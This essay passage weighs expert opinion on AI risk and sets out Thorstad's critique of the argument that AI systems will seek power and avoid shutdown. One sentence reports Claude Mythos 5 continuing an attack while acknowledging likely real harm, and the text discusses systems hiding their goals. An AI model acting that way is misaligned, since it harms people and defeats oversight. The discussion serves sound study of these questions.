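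Suppose one person examines the instrumental argument from scratch and accepts it in a paper, and ten experts read the paper and agree. A novice who gives the argument a 20 per cent chance of being sound then learns that the ten experts accept it. An expert who examines the argument independently has a 60 per cent chance of accepting it if it is sound and a 30 per cent chance if it is not, so an independent acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 2. The novice multiplies ten of these ratios together, as if the experts had examined the argument independently, and wrongly becomes almost certain that it is sound.

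| How the ten experts formed their opinions | Likelihood ratio | 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Each examined the argument independently | 1,024 | 99.6% |
| They read one paper and were as likely to agree if it was wrong | 2 | 33% |
| They read one paper and checked it a little (90% would agree if it was right, 80% if it was wrong) | 6.5 | 62% |

In the second row, all the evidence comes from the paper's author. In the third, each reader adds a little evidence, and ten readers who checked the paper separately add more together than the author did.

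Rejections also matter in the third row. A reader has a 10 per cent chance of rejecting the paper if its argument is sound and a 20 per cent chance if it is not, so each rejection halves the odds that the argument is sound. If two more experts had read the paper and rejected it, the novice's confidence in the argument should fall from 62 to 29 per cent. She may never learn of these rejections if she looks only at experts who cite the paper with approval.

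Surveys could reduce double counting by asking experts how they reached their opinions. They could also ask for two probabilities, one based on the expert's own reading of the arguments and one that takes other people's views into account. Lewis accepted this distinction in a discussion of *In defence of epistemic modesty*, and granted that double counting "remains challenging". If experts report only the second probability, an outsider who averages their answers will count the most influential opinions many times.

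### How much to trust one's own judgement

Some people have good reason to distrust their own reading of an argument. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who wrote a radical alternative history of the ancient world. Velikovsky seemed obviously right, then the rebuttals did, and then the replies to the rebuttals. Alexander stopped going back and forth only after he read other cranks, who were nearly as convincing and contradicted one another. He concluded that he could not tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history, and decided to believe the professors however convincing the next crank might be. He considers this correct reasoning about evidence, because an argument that would sound just as convincing if it were false has a likelihood ratio of 1.

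A novice can try the same check on AI risk by reading Carlsmith, then Thorstad, then a reply to Thorstad. If each seems unanswerable when she reads it, her feeling of being convinced is very weak evidence that an argument is right. Alexander could defer to the professors because they largely agree about ancient history, but AI researchers disagree about catastrophe. A novice who distrusts her own judgement therefore has no consensus to adopt and will mostly have to stay unsure.

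Alexander doesn't recommend this attitude for everything. He trusts his own reasoning on most subjects. He is also glad that some people never learn to ignore strange arguments, because only they can discover that a basic and widely held belief is wrong.

Lewis asks nearly everyone to be modest on nearly every subject. In one of his examples, Adam and Beatrice are equally good judges and have heard all of each other's reasons, but Adam is 80 per cent sure that a tree is an oak and Beatrice is only 40 per cent sure. An outsider who knew nothing else would say 60 per cent. Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should say 60 per cent too, because neither has grounds to think the other is the one who made a mistake. The leaves' close resemblance to oak leaves gives Adam no reason to go higher, because he already took it into account when he said 80 per cent. If he averaged the 60 with his own 80, he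 would get 70, which gives his opinion three times the weight of Beatrice's.

Lewis recommends that, on most questions, people find the relevant experts, believe what they agree on, and have little confidence in any answer where they disagree. On AI risk, this advice counts against confident dismissal as much as confident alarm. It is less useful for deciding who the relevant experts are, which is also disputed.

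Lewis also supports a version of the expertise test. He imagines a population of perfect reasoners who all share the correct opinion, until one night they lose some of their knowledge and judgement, each to a different degree. They wake up disagreeing, with no memory of their old opinion. If those who lost least now give higher probabilities than the rest, Lewis thinks they should extrapolate the trend and go higher still. That is good advice if ignorance biased everyone in the same direction, but not if their errors were random.

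Averaging opinions also has limits. Lewis points out that the average of 100 people's guesses has about a tenth of the error of a single guess, but this assumes their errors are independent. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation of 0.3, averaging 100 opinions is only about as good as averaging three independent ones.

Yudkowsky's rule that "meta should be spice, not meat" gives the opposite advice, to rely mainly on the arguments. In *The Correct Contrarian Cluster*, he is pessimistic about telling from the outside which dissenters are right. The best outside sign he can offer is that a profession has ignored its own experimental results for decades, and he admits he has no such complaint about AI. A listener therefore has to judge the case for AI risk by its arguments.

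A listener can defer to experts on some steps of an argument and judge others for herself. For example, she can decide on her own whether "useful" implies "pursued at any cost", while relying on researchers for how training shapes a system's goals.

### What Thorstad's analysis adds to a poll

Thorstad's critique of June 2026 shows what someone can learn by examining the instrumental argument instead of counting its supporters. It separates three claims that discussions often run together:

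1. Power would help agents with many different goals to achieve them.
2. Many intelligent agents will pursue power.
3. Many will pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently loses control of its future.

Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe needs the third claim, but many statements of the idea establish only the first or assume that it leads to the second. In Gates's interviews, 60 per cent of the researchers who answered called the instrumental argument valid at some point. Some of them may have meant only that power is useful, and the percentage does not show how many.

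Thorstad also examines a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which supporters use to argue that most goals favour avoiding shutdown. The main idea is to count possibilities. Suppose a system can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or enter a room where it can reach three others and stay in whichever has the highest value. If all four outcomes have different values, shutdown ranks highest in only a quarter of the possible orderings, so in the other three quarters the system does better by continuing to run.

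Thorstad replies with an example called Dreamland. It replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the system can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. If Dreamland has nine states and the room still has three, the highest value falls in Dreamland in three quarters of the arrangements. By the same reasoning, most systems would choose to go there. If they would, the danger has an easy remedy. If a sensible system would instead treat Dreamland much like being switched off, counting states does not predict how it will respond to shutdown either.

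Thorstad's more basic objection is that a system acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. Someone who helps an old lady across the street could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her, and most rearrangements of his values would favour one of those crimes. He is still unlikely to commit one because his upbringing made him decent, and training might do the same for an AI system.

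Defenders can reply with the alignment argument, which does not depend on counting. According to Thorstad, they add that goals which work well in training can produce bad behaviour in new situations. Thorstad answers that language models now understand human morality well. When asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the search for a cancer cure, GPT-4o refused and explained why.

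A defender can say that knowing the right answer is different from acting on it, and that a system hiding its goals would give the same reply. In Anthropic's edited transcript, Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking while acknowledging that real harm had become more likely. This is a small example of the gap between knowing and acting, though far from an attempt to disempower humanity. Defenders can also point out that Carlsmith's fourth claim is only that *some* misaligned systems will seek power over people, so Thorstad's third claim would be stronger than they need. But then it would not be enough for them to argue that power is useful for almost any goal. They would also have to show how often training produces systems that care so little about people. That is a question about how training works, and researchers can partly investigate it with experiments.

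### Agreement from people who are poorly placed to know

Listeners sometimes become less confident in a view because of who else holds it. Philosophers discuss this as the reverse of peer disagreement. If two friends who are equally good at arithmetic get different totals for a restaurant bill, each should become less sure. In the reverse case, a person agrees with someone whose judgement they have reason to distrust. Blanchard, in *The Problem of Unwelcome Epistemic Company*, quotes Noam Chomsky's story about Leon Trotsky, whose opponents accused him of agreeing with the fascists about the Soviet Union. Trotsky replied that his criticism was true, whoever else might be making it. Blanchard nonetheless thinks such agreement can be a sign that a belief is false or was reached by a faulty process.

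The first of these warnings applies only to supporters who are wrong more often than chance, and such people are rare. Vaz and Mata's participants forgot that an ignorant person is still right about half the time on questions with two possible answers. Someone who got all of 20 such questions wrong would be as useful a guide as someone who got them all right, but a person guessing would get all 20 wrong only about once in a million attempts. People can easily overestimate how common such supporters are because ignorant people get nearly everything wrong on open-ended questions, such as who governs a distant country.

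Reversing a bad opinion also gives little guidance when there are many alternatives. Suppose a man watches *The Terminator* and becomes certain that machines will exterminate humanity by 2030. He is surely overconfident, but his mistake does not help anyone decide whether the risk is 0.1, 5 or 30 per cent. He may still be right that the risk is above zero.

Foolish supporters often seem to discredit a view because the listener also knows that better-informed people reject it. Only that rejection should count against the view, and the trend in opinion with expertise already includes it. A listener who lowers her estimate because of the trend, and again because the view is popular with ignorant people, counts the same comparison twice.

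The warning about a faulty process is more useful, but mainly to people who share the possible source of bias with those who agree with them. Suppose a researcher rejects the instrumental argument and notices that the colleagues who agree with her most strongly own shares in AI companies. If she owns none, this gives her little reason to doubt her own reasoning. If she owns shares too, the same bias may well affect her, and she should recheck her objection. If it still holds up, her colleagues' shares are no reason to abandon it.
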